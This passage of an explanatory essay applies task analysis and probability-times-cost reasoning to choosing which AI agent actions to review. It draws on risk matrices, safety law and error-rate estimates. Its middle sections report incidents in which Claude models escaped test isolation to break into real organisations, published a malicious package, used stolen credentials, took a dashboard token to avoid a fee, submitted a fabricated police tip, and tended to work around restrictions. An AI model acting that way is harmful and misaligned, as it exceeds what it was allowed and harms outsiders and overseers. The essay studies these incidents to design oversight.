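This is still too high, and 3.3 still exceeds the limit for a leaf. The analyst adds a second check, a program that compares the account number the agent entered with the number in the notice. If this stops nine out of ten entry errors, the expected loss of 3.3 falls from $40 to $4:

$111 − $36 = $75

Every leaf is now within $20, and the whole task is within $80. Deciding whether the phone call and the program are worth their price requires a separate calculation.

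Scheduling payments now has the largest remaining loss of the five original operations, at $30, since operation 3 is down to $29. The firm can accept this loss because the total is within its limit, though by only $5. If the agent made scheduling errors in 2.4% of months instead of 2%, the total would rise to $81 and the task would fail.

### Why the reviews end up in one place

Both reviews in the example are inside operation 3. The agent gets the report wrong in one month out of ten, more often than it makes any other error, but nobody reviews how it writes the report. A forged notice gets through about once in eleven years, and the firm makes a phone call to prevent it.

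If the firm had looked only at the probability of failure, it would have started by reviewing the report and the collection of invoices, which together account for $4 of the $246 expected loss. If it had looked only at the cost, it would have checked how the agent reads a notice as carefully as whether the supplier sent it, because either failure can lose $20,000. Multiplying probability by cost gives an expected loss of $10 for reading the notice and $150 for verifying its sender.

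A uniform policy requiring a manager to approve each of the five operations would probably also have missed the forgery. At operation 3, the manager would have seen a request to change a supplier's bank details, apparently justified by the same forged notice that had deceived the agent, and would have had no particular reason to phone anyone. The analyst thought of the phone call only after separating the question of who sent the notice from the rest of the operation.

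Zhang and colleagues compared these ways of choosing which actions to check in a simulation of 20 sets of 6,000 agent runs, with 20 actions per run. Of the actions, 58% only read information, 28% made reversible changes, and 14% were irreversible. Each action had a probability of failure and a cost between 0 and 1, but the system that chose which actions to check had only noisy estimates of both. It gave the highest-ranked actions the strongest check available: human approval for costly irreversible actions, a trial in an isolated copy of the system for reversible ones, and an automated check for the rest. All the rankings had the same computing budget.

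| Actions ranked by | Runs with a serious failure | Average harm per run | Actions sent for human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Cost of failure | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Probability × cost | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |

Ranking by probability times cost gave the lowest average harm. Ranking by cost alone prevented slightly more of the serious failures (defined by Zhang and colleagues as those with a cost of at least 0.45) but let through more of the small ones. A firm that mainly wants to avoid serious failures might therefore prefer to rank by cost.

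The simulation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Zhang and colleagues assumed that human approval removes 96% of failures, the isolated trial 85% and the automated check 58%. They also measured harm as the total cost of the failures, which inherently favors ranking by expected cost. The more informative result is that ranking by expected cost kept its advantage when the estimates of p and c contained errors.

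The choice of check also mattered. CASEL compares the expected loss that each check would leave with the resources the check uses. It had serious failures in 7.02% of runs and needed fewer human approvals than ranking by probability times cost. With only the automated check available, it had serious failures in 15.53% of runs. In the invoice example, having a program reread the notice would check the right step but would be a poor substitute for the phone call.

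One result seems to count against a tolerance for the whole task. Zhang and colleagues gave each run a budget of expected loss, which each unchecked action reduced. Once the budget ran out, the remaining actions needed a check. With the same amount of computing, serious failures rose to 11.82% of runs, because the system used its checks on harmless actions that came late. The invented firm avoids this by comparing all the leaves before the agent starts. But that requires a complete list of the agent's steps, which nobody has for an agent that makes up its plan as it goes.

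### A rival criterion: divide until somebody can check the result

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a different stopping rule for dividing an agent's work. Under "contract-first decomposition", nobody delegates a subtask without a precise way to verify its outcome. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps dividing the subtask until each piece suits an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, offer the rule as part of a framework they have not tested. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has since built on the idea in a plan for evaluating platforms that host agents, but its researchers have not yet run the evaluation.

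The two criteria often lead to the same decision. The agent's mistakes in collecting invoices cost little and are easy to find by checking the suppliers' monthly statements, so an analyst would stop dividing that operation under either rule. Mistakes in the original operation 3 cost a lot, and nobody can tell from an email alone whether the supplier really wrote it, so the analyst would keep dividing it under either rule. The criteria also tend to agree because when somebody can easily detect a failure before it does harm, and actually checks, few failures get through and the expected loss is low.

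The two rules give different results for steps where an error costs little but the output is hard to verify. Suppose the agent's report includes a paragraph about which suppliers seem to be getting less reliable. Half the time it is unhelpful, and the manager wastes $20 worth of time on it. The expected loss is $10, so under the p × c rule the analyst doesn't divide the step further. Under contract-first decomposition, the system would have to keep dividing. It could separate out the number of late deliveries and the changes in price, which a program can check, but that would still leave the judgement that combines them, which a program can't check. For highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, Tomašev and colleagues recommend that a person specify what is wanted and give repeated feedback. That may be sensible for a logo, but it is a lot of effort for a paragraph in an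 internal report.

Tomašev and colleagues partly anticipate this with a "complexity floor". Tasks that are short, unimportant and almost certain to succeed fall below it and can skip the whole procedure, because the overhead might exceed their value. The paragraph about suppliers is unimportant but far from certain to be right, so it would not clearly qualify. Under the probability-times-cost rule, a very low cost of failure can make up for a high probability.

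The criteria also disagree about steps that are easy to verify but ruinous if they go wrong. A program can compare the bank details that the agent enters with those in the notice, so contract-first decomposition does not require dividing "enter the new details" further. Under the p × c rule, however, the step had an expected loss of $40 until the firm ran that comparison, because a loss stays in the total until somebody makes the failure rarer or less expensive. A precise check may do neither if it comes too late, as when a bank statement shows where the $20,000 went only after the payment, or if it tests the wrong thing, as when the agent's entry matches a forged notice.

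Besides verification, Tomašev and colleagues want tighter limits on authority and liability for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade. They also consider a subtask's importance when deciding how to arrange the work. Someone who followed their whole framework would probably protect the bank details, but because of these other provisions rather than the rule for when to stop dividing.

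*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, combines the two considerations in a table. Tier 4, the most autonomous, is for well-defined, easily verified tasks that the AI has a mature record of doing well and in which an error would do little harm. If an error could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, the same task drops to tier 2. Tasks that are hard to verify get tier 1, even when an error would do little harm. HAIF therefore treats high-consequence tasks as an analyst using p × c would, and low-consequence tasks that are hard to verify more as Tomašev and colleagues would. An AI system starts as "unproven" on each type of task, however capable it is in general, and has to earn its record there.

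It seems better to use the p × c rule to decide whether to divide an operation, and verifiability to decide where to divide it. Dividing operation 3 was useful because somebody could check each part in a different way, by rereading the notice, phoning the supplier, or comparing two numbers. Dividing operation 4 gave the firm three smaller numbers but no new idea for a remedy.

### Uses of hierarchical task analysis for AI agents

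Little work from 2025 and 2026 applies HTA itself to AI agents, and the level of detail in the examples below depends on criteria other than p × c.

*Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed proposal, which is to replace one large, incomprehensible AI system with many small agents that people can understand and direct. Its example is the work of railway traffic controllers during a disruption. After interviewing or observing the controllers, an analyst draws an HTA tree, starts from the most detailed subtasks and rates each as low, medium or high on three criteria: whether its purpose is clear, whether a person can follow how it reaches its result, and whether it is a manageable size. If a subtask does not score high on all three, the analyst moves up a level and repeats the rating there.

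By these criteria, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor job for a small agent because it combines several actions and trade-offs. Listing the trains that a disruption affects at a given place and time is a better one, because anyone can state what information it needs and what rule it follows. Moving up a level, as the upward search does, can help if a subtask is too small to make sense alone, but it makes a subtask that is already too broad even broader.

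Dettling and colleagues solve a different problem from Annett and Duncan's. Even if a person understands exactly how an agent identifies the affected trains, the agent may miss one, with serious consequences. Their criteria make such a failure easier to find but don't specify how much effort to spend looking for it. The team has not yet built or tested the agents.

Some of the same researchers use task analysis to decide which work to give to AI. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, draw on HTA to list the subtasks in a job, then ask whether people would still use their knowledge and keep learning if AI took over part of it. In their fictitious example, a heating and ventilation company prepares quotations for customers. If AI analyses all the project data, employees may gradually lose the understanding they need to judge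 its proposals. In the p × c rule, p depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, so an estimate made while they are still experienced may become too optimistic a few years later.

In *Human Tool* (2026), an AI model does the task analysis itself. A prompt tells it to break the user's goal into tasks and subtasks, and to label each one as work for the AI or work that requires the user. The AI takes the analysis, computation and information processing that it can do independently. The division depends on who is able or needed to do the work, and the prompt sets no limit on expected loss. A more tentative proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites Annett and Duncan's 1967 paper and suggests that a hierarchical task analysis of a team's workflow could help an AI system reason about the task and tell its user when it lacks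 some specialised knowledge.

*AI Agents and Human Performance*, from the consultancy Human Reliability, comes closer to the original purpose of finding failures. It extends HTA to tasks that people and AI systems share. In its example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With AI, these three steps become seven. The AI monitors the reading and alerts the operator, who reviews its recommendation and then confirms or overrides it. The AI adjusts the valve, the operator watches the result, and the supervisor reviews the log. Most of the new steps are reviews, and people can fail at those too, for instance by trusting a wrong recommendation when they are short of time. An analyst who adds a review to the tree should also estimate p, the probability of failure, for that review.

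Human Reliability also advises analysts to find out how people actually do a job before introducing AI. In a study of intensive care, its consultant learned that nurses sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available. The nurses did not want managers to know about this, and because it was against hospital rules, a tree based on those rules would have left it out.

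The same could happen with the invoices. Suppose the clerk who used to pay them always phoned a supplier before changing its bank details, although no manual mentioned it. An analyst who worked from the manual would leave the call out of the tree, and the agent would not make it. If the analyst then took p from the clerk's record, they would greatly underestimate the danger of forged notices to the agent's work.

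## What a failure costs and how much loss is acceptable

In the invoice example, each failure had a fixed cost. A payment to a fraudster cost $20,000, the amount that left the account. Real failures usually cost more than the missing money. Part of the cost may fall on people outside the firm, and the total often depends on how soon somebody notices the failure.

### What to count

Direct damage is the loss the failure itself causes, such as the stolen $20,000. Repair is the work of putting things right, including redoing any later work that needs it and finding out what else went wrong. Finding out what else went wrong can take more effort than fixing the original problem.

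In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs for cases where its Claude models had reached the real internet from tests that should have had no connection. It found three break-ins at real organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found nothing else as serious. An analyst who counted only the damage from the break-ins would have left out the work of searching and reviewing these records.

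Harm to outsiders is the easiest part to omit because it never appears in the firm's accounts. With its two reviews in place, the firm in the invoice example was within its limits. Confirming who had sent a change of bank details had an expected loss of $15 against a limit of $20, and the whole task had an expected loss of $75 against a limit of $80. Suppose that tracing a stolen payment also takes $3,000 of staff and lawyers' time. The cost of a failure in operation 3 rises to $23,000, which raises the expected loss to $17.25 for the leaf and $79.35 for the task, both still within their limits.

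But the supplier is also short of cash, and loses $5,000 when its money doesn't arrive. If the analyst counts this, a failure costs $28,000. The expected loss is then $21 for the leaf and $86.60 for the task, and both fail the stopping rule. Whether the firm needs another review therefore depends on whether it counts the supplier's loss.

### Harm that grows until somebody notices

Some failures keep doing harm until somebody stops them. A simple way to write their cost is

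c = c₀ + g × t

where c₀ is the cost that the failure causes at once, g is the further harm per day, and t is the number of days until somebody detects the failure and stops it. The expected loss is then p × (c₀ + g × t).

Suppose an agent updates the prices in an online shop, and in 5% of months it sets one price too low on the first day. Correcting the mistake costs $200, and the shop loses $40 on each day that the wrong price stays up. If an employee reviews the prices after 30 days, the expected loss is

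0.05 × ($200 + $40 × 30) = 0.05 × $1,400 = $70

If the employee reviews them after seven days, it is

0.05 × ($200 + $40 × 7) = 0.05 × $480 = $24

With a tolerance of $50, the operation passes only with the earlier review, although the agent makes the mistake just as often. A review lowers p if it catches a failure before it does harm, as the phone call to the supplier does, and lowers c by shortening t if it catches the failure afterwards.

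Later review can't reduce the cost below c₀. If a fraudster empties the receiving account within minutes, c₀ includes almost all of the $20,000, and checking the bank statement daily instead of monthly recovers very little, so the firm has to review the change of bank details before the payment.

Harm rarely grows at a steady rate. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a break-in that began when Claude Mythos 5, which believed it was in a simulation, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. At that rate it would have reached 360 systems in a day. The rate might well have fallen, because some of the early downloads came from automated scanners that check packages for malware. But one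 of those scanners belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. Removing the package stopped it from spreading but did not disable the stolen credentials.

It would also be a mistake to set t to the time until the next scheduled review without asking whether that review would find the failure. The fourth break-in happened in January, but Anthropic's July search missed it because the search did not cover every run with internet access. The two victims of the earlier break-ins that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

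### Why reversibility depends on context

An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state in time and without too much effort or expense. Reversibility reduces c, the cost of a failure, and makes it useful to review the action afterward. If an action is irreversible, a later review can only limit further harm.

The same action can be reversible in one place and irreversible in another. Suppose an agent deletes a report that took an employee 40 hours to write, at $50 an hour. Without a backup, the firm loses $2,000. With a backup from the previous night, it loses at most a day's work and the few minutes it takes to restore the file, or a little over $400. The firm again loses $2,000 if it keeps backups for only 30 days and nobody misses the report until day 31, or if the agent has permission to delete the backups and deletes them too.

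An analyst therefore can't work out the cost of a failure, c, from a list that labels each of the agent's tools as reversible or irreversible. Wrongly deleting a file has a lower cost in a folder with backups than in one without, but somebody should test that the backups work before relying on the lower figure.

Undoing an action may also leave its consequences in place. PyPI could remove the package, but the 15 systems had already run it. An employee can delete a confidential document from a public website in seconds, but people who have read it will still know what it said.

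### Rare large losses

A 10% chance of losing $100 has the same expected loss as a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million:

0.1 × $100 = $10

0.00001 × $1,000,000 = $10

Under the p × c rule, an analyst treats a 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 the same as a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million, because both have an expected cost of $10 per attempt. This makes sense for an organisation that can absorb either loss and repeats the operation many times. A company that makes a million attempts a year would lose about $10 million either way, from about 100,000 small failures or about ten large ones. If it paid $30 per attempt to prevent the large losses, it would spend $30 million to save $10 million.

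The argument is weaker for a firm that owns $500,000 and makes 1,000 attempts a year, because expected loss is an average over many attempts and a bankrupt firm can't make any more. The small failures cost the firm about $10,000 a year, which it can plan for. The large failure will probably never happen, but each year there is a 1% chance that it bankrupts the firm, and over 20 years the chance is nearly one in five.

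Even people who could survive a large loss would often rather accept a small, certain loss than risk it. Economists call this risk aversion, and a common model of it values wealth by its logarithm, so that losing half of one's money is equally bad however much one has. In this model, someone with $2 million should pay up to about $14 to avoid the 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million. Someone with $1.01 million, who would have only $10,000 left after the loss, should pay up to about $47. Both should pay up to about $10 to avoid the 10% chance of losing $100.

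An analyst can include this in the rule by raising c. For the person with $1.01 million, the loss of $1 million would count as about $4.7 million. Raising c doesn't work for a loss that people refuse to risk for any amount of money, since no finite c would represent it.

When part of a loss falls on others, the firm and the victims may want different amounts of care. The firm with $500,000 can't lose more than it has, so half of a $1 million loss would fall on its creditors or victims. If it counts only its own money, the rare failure has an expected loss of $5, and the firm will take less care over it than over the loss of $100. The victims have good reason to want more care, because the firm keeps the savings from all the attempts that went well without a review, and the person harmed by the one bad attempt gets none of them.

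A sensible compromise is to use p × c for losses the firm can absorb repeatedly, and to set a separate limit on the chance of any loss that would ruin the firm or seriously harm outsiders. Some schemes leave probability out entirely for the worst outcomes.

### Risk matrices and their critics

Safety teams screen tasks with risk matrices, which avoid multiplying probability by cost. A typical matrix has bands of probability on one side, bands of severity on the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. A firm could use one to choose which of an agent's actions to review.

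Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared these ratings with the underlying numbers. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which the matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

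A risk matrix works worst when the more severe failures are also the rarer ones. For example, a matrix might divide probability and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, into two bands at 0.5. A failure with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 falls in the lower band for both, so it rates low. A failure with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 falls in the upper band for probability, so it rates medium. But the first has an expected loss of 0.14 and the second only 0.035. Cox warns that for hazards with this pattern, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. An agent's failures may often follow this pattern, as in the invoice example, where the agent often got the low-stakes report wrong and seldom paid a fraudster.

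Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like to agree with expected loss. At a minimum, every risk with the top rating should have a larger expected loss than every risk with the bottom rating. The lowest band of probability starts at zero, so each of its cells includes almost impossible risks, whose expected loss is close to zero. A matrix that gives any of those cells the top rating, even the one for "very unlikely but catastrophic", therefore can't be consistent with p × c.

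One reply is that expected loss is the wrong standard here. A safety team may deliberately give a rare catastrophe the top rating, for the same reasons that a 1-in-100,000 chance of ruin is worse than a 10% chance of losing $100. This is a fair answer if the team openly discloses this choice, and Cox himself recommends explaining the judgements built into a matrix.

Practitioners also reply that a matrix is mainly an aid to discussion. It keeps a meeting focused, and the people in the room know things about the hazards that the matrix leaves out. That defence doesn't help much if a program automatically uses the rating to determine whether an agent's action gets reviewed, because there is no discussion.

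Better bands can partly fix the problem. Suppose the top of each band is ten times its bottom, and the rating is the sum of the two band numbers. Two failures with the same rating can still differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100, and a failure can rate one step higher than another whose expected loss is almost ten times larger. But a failure that rates two steps higher never has the smaller expected loss. Such a rating may be good enough for a first screening when nobody knows p to within a factor of ten.

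### Who sets the tolerance

Annett lets the stakeholders agree on how much loss is acceptable. This works well when the people who set the limit also bear the loss. A firm has an incentive to set the limit too high when it saves money by reviewing less and its suppliers or the public bear the extra risk.

British safety law limits this freedom. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators call this reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate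 to the risk.

As a formula, an employer may omit a precaution only if

k > D × d

where k is the cost of the precaution, d is the expected harm it would prevent, and D is a factor greater than 1. The law doesn't fix D, but regulators expect it to be larger when the possible harm is greater.

ALARP differs from the p × c rule because it has no fixed level at which an employer can stop looking for precautions. In the invoice example, scheduling errors still cost the firm $30 a month, which it accepted. Suppose that for $1 a month the bank would block duplicate payments and save the firm $24. Under the p × c rule, the firm can ignore the offer because the task already passes. By the reasoning behind ALARP, it should accept. (The law itself concerns health and safety, so it wouldn't apply to these invoices.)

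The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, also publishes rough limits. It regards a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as about the highest tolerable for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers risks below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. The stricter limit for the public protects people who have little say in the decision.

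The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. These are the same two quantities as in the p × c rule, though the Act doesn't require anyone to multiply them. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems to be commensurate with their risks, their autonomy and the context of their use. Under Article 9, the provider of such a system must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. This resembles setting one tolerance for each leaf and another for the whole task, but the Act gives no figure for either.

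As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An agent that only pays a firm's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk even then.

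Other parts of the Act do apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first prohibitions and the rules on AI literacy began to apply in February 2025, and the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says that a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December. None of these rules specifies how closely a firm should review an agent's work.

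### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and remembered seeing someone who matched the description. It had made up the tip, and the page contained no description. Anthropic reported the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, which covers several kinds of unintended action on real websites.

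The agent's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. ABC News's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

An analyst who drew a tree for this job beforehand would probably have given "submit a form" a very low cost. The obvious failure is a meaningless message that an employee at some company deletes in a minute, so c might be $1. Whoever wrote the instructions had apparently thought about purchases and destructive actions but did not see an ordinary form as dangerous.

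A more careful analyst would have averaged over all the pages the agent might visit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one form in 10,000 goes to the police, a hospital or a similar service, and that a false message there does $5,000 of harm. This raises the average cost of a message by only 50 cents, to about $1.50, so the operation would still look harmless. But if the agent sent a million messages, about 100 of them would be false reports to such services, costing people who had never agreed to the test $500,000 in total. To see the problem, the analyst would have needed a tolerance for the whole programme of tests.

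The actual harm seems to have been small. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, and Anthropic describes the impact of the incidents as minimal. But c should reflect what could have happened as well as what did, and the police have not explained why the tip went to spam. If detectives had received it, they might have spent hours on it. The police judged the harm differently, pointing out in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. An analyst's $1 does not account for them.

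Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. The police, who say they heard about it on 7 October, called the delay unacceptable. Nobody read the message, so g was probably close to zero and the delay may have added little harm. The delay would have mattered much more if detectives had been working on the tip, because the agent had left the contact fields empty and they could not have questioned the sender. The delay also gave other agents time to make similar mistakes.

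The cost of failure would have been even harder to estimate for other incidents in the report, because the agent took steps that no analyst was likely to put in the tree. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. An analyst would probably have assumed that a failure would mean a wrong figure in the researcher's results. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to a tendency to work around restrictions instead of stopping. For an agent with this tendency, the analyst has to base c on what the agent's access allows it to do, as well as on the steps it is supposed to take.

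The ALARP test might have prevented the false tip even with a poor estimate of c. Blocking form submissions on live websites takes little effort, and the agent could have practised on saved copies of the pages, so it would have been hard to argue that blocking them was grossly disproportionate to the risk of sending invented messages to strangers. After the incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

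## Estimating how often an agent fails

In the invoice example, the analyst assigned each operation a probability of failure, p. For human work, an analyst can almost look this up, because ergonomists have been compiling tables of human error rates since the 1960s. Nobody has comparable tables for AI agents. The analyst can instead use published test results, the firm's own records or the agent's assessment of its own work, but these may give very different values of p for the same operation.

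### Error rates for people

The simplest way to estimate how often people make a mistake is to ask someone who knows the job. Human reliability analysis, the field that estimates error rates for nuclear plants and other dangerous workplaces, still depends heavily on such judgements. Its most widely used method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and published in 1983. According to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), THERP's figures come from reactor control rooms, weapons factories and chemical plants, as well as from experts' estimates. The analyst breaks a task into subtasks, finds the closest match for each in 27 tables, and multiplies its error rate by factors for stress, the type of task and inexperience. THERP also adjusts for errors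 that make one another more likely.

For a routine, repetitive action, THERP gives an error rate of 0.003 to 0.01 (three to ten errors in 1,000 attempts). Each entry also has an error factor, which shows how uncertain the rate is. If the rate is 0.001 and the error factor is 5, the plausible range is from 0.001 / 5 = 0.0002 to 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. If a failure costs $10,000, the expected loss is between $2 and $50, so the operation could pass or fail a tolerance of $20.

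The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Williams published in 1986, relies more on the conditions of work. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, give the example of a plant operator who has to isolate a bypass route. The basic error rate for this type of task is 0.003. Inexperience can triple it, but the assessor judges that only 40% of this effect applies, so the multiplier is 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.8. The assessor does the same for an unfamiliar technique that is the opposite of the usual one, a mistaken idea of the risk, conflicting objectives and low morale:

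0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4 × 2.2 × 1.12 ≈ 0.27

The conditions raise the error rate about 90-fold. An assessor who thought the operator understood the risk would leave out the 3.4 and get 0.08.

Barry Kirwan tested HEART empirically and judged its accuracy reasonable, but he did not rank it clearly above or below the other methods he tried. Adhikari and colleagues point out that Williams never fully released the data behind the multipliers, and that the method treats the conditions as independent. They also think managers and regulators trust the numbers too much. In their view, human reliability analysis is arguably most useful for roughly ranking possible errors while a system can still be improved. A rough ranking helps an analyst decide where to look first, but it is less useful for deciding when to stop, because that requires an actual value of p.

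Boring and Gertman warn against applying a table of error rates to the wrong kind of work. The first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453 requires 3,996 critical keystrokes. At THERP's error rate for routine actions, a concert pianist would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes in every performance, too many to sustain a career. Using that rate for an AI agent's tool calls would be at least as bad a mismatch, because THERP's tables describe people at control panels.

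### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring the results. If an agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks, its failure rate is 20%. A firm can use that rate as p only if its own work resembles the benchmark tasks and it counts the same outcomes as failures.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how often an agent succeeds at tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the agent takes. METR gives the agent tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

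For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a forum post that quotes METR's report (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) puts the usual ratio between the two horizons at about five to one.

With both horizons, an analyst can estimate the failure rate for a task of any length. Rearranging a formula from METR (2026) gives

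P(t) = 1 / (1 + (h/t)^β)

where P(t) is the probability of failing at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly failures increase with length. GPT-5's two horizons imply that β is about 0.8. For a five-minute task the formula then gives a failure rate of about 6%, and to get down to 1% the task would have to take a person only about 30 seconds.

Newer models have much longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports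 that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The same update found weaker results on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A firm whose agent writes strategy papers therefore can't take p from an agent's record in programming.

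Even for software, a time horizon is a poor way to estimate the small probabilities that the p × c rule often needs. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve to shorter tasks instead is risky. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. The estimated 6% failure rate for GPT-5 on a five-minute task could therefore be much too low.

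They also found that an agent's repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. If the attempts were independent and the fitted curve were correct, all the attempts at a task would agree in about 60% of cases, but they agreed in 83%. METR reports a similar pattern. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

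An agent with an average failure rate of 50% across many kinds of task could have a rate close to zero or close to 100% on any one of them. A firm that gives an agent the same job every day could therefore learn more from a few trials of that job than from a very precise benchmark score.

### A firm's own records

Records of an agent's past work have the advantage of covering the right tasks, done with the firm's own data and tools. Benchmark results can differ greatly from results on such work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as those Google reports. If the failure curve has its usual slope, overestimating the horizon 33-fold means that a predicted failure rate of 20% would actually be more than 80%. Naam is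 arguing against forecasts of rapid AI progress, and part of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of task. Still, the gap is a good reason for a firm to check a benchmark against its own experience.

The failure rate estimated from records is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, but failures are hard to count. Suppose an agent has matched 2,000 invoices to orders, and suppliers and staff have complained about 20 of them. This suggests a failure rate of 1%. An employee then carefully checks 200 randomly chosen matches and finds six errors, or 3%. The lower figure includes only the errors that somebody noticed. The agent's log can't be used to correct it, because the log records that the agent finished but not whether its matches were right.

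Records are less useful for rare events. In the invoice example, the agent accepts a forged notice of new bank details with a probability of 0.0075 a month, or about once in 11 years. The firm can't wait that long to find out whether the estimate is right, but it can split it into two parts. Suppose forged notices arrive in 2.5% of months and the agent accepts 30% of them:

0.025 × 0.3 = 0.0075

The firm's bank may know roughly how often such frauds occur. The firm can estimate how often the agent fails on forged notices by sending it 100 of them in a test system with no access to real money. If the firm finds no failures, that limits how large p is likely to be but doesn't prove that p is zero.

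### From a task to its steps, and back

Benchmarks and records usually give a failure rate for whole tasks, whereas the p × c rule needs one for each operation. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. The task succeeds only if every step does, which has a probability of (1 − p)^n. The probability that the task fails is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

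With a failure rate of 1% per step and 100 steps, P is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Solving for p gives the rate per step:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

If an agent fails at 20% of its 50-step tasks, its failure rate per step, p, is 1 − 0.8^(1/50), or about 0.45%. To fail at no more than 5% of 100-step tasks, it would need a rate of about 0.05%, or one failure in nearly 2,000 steps.

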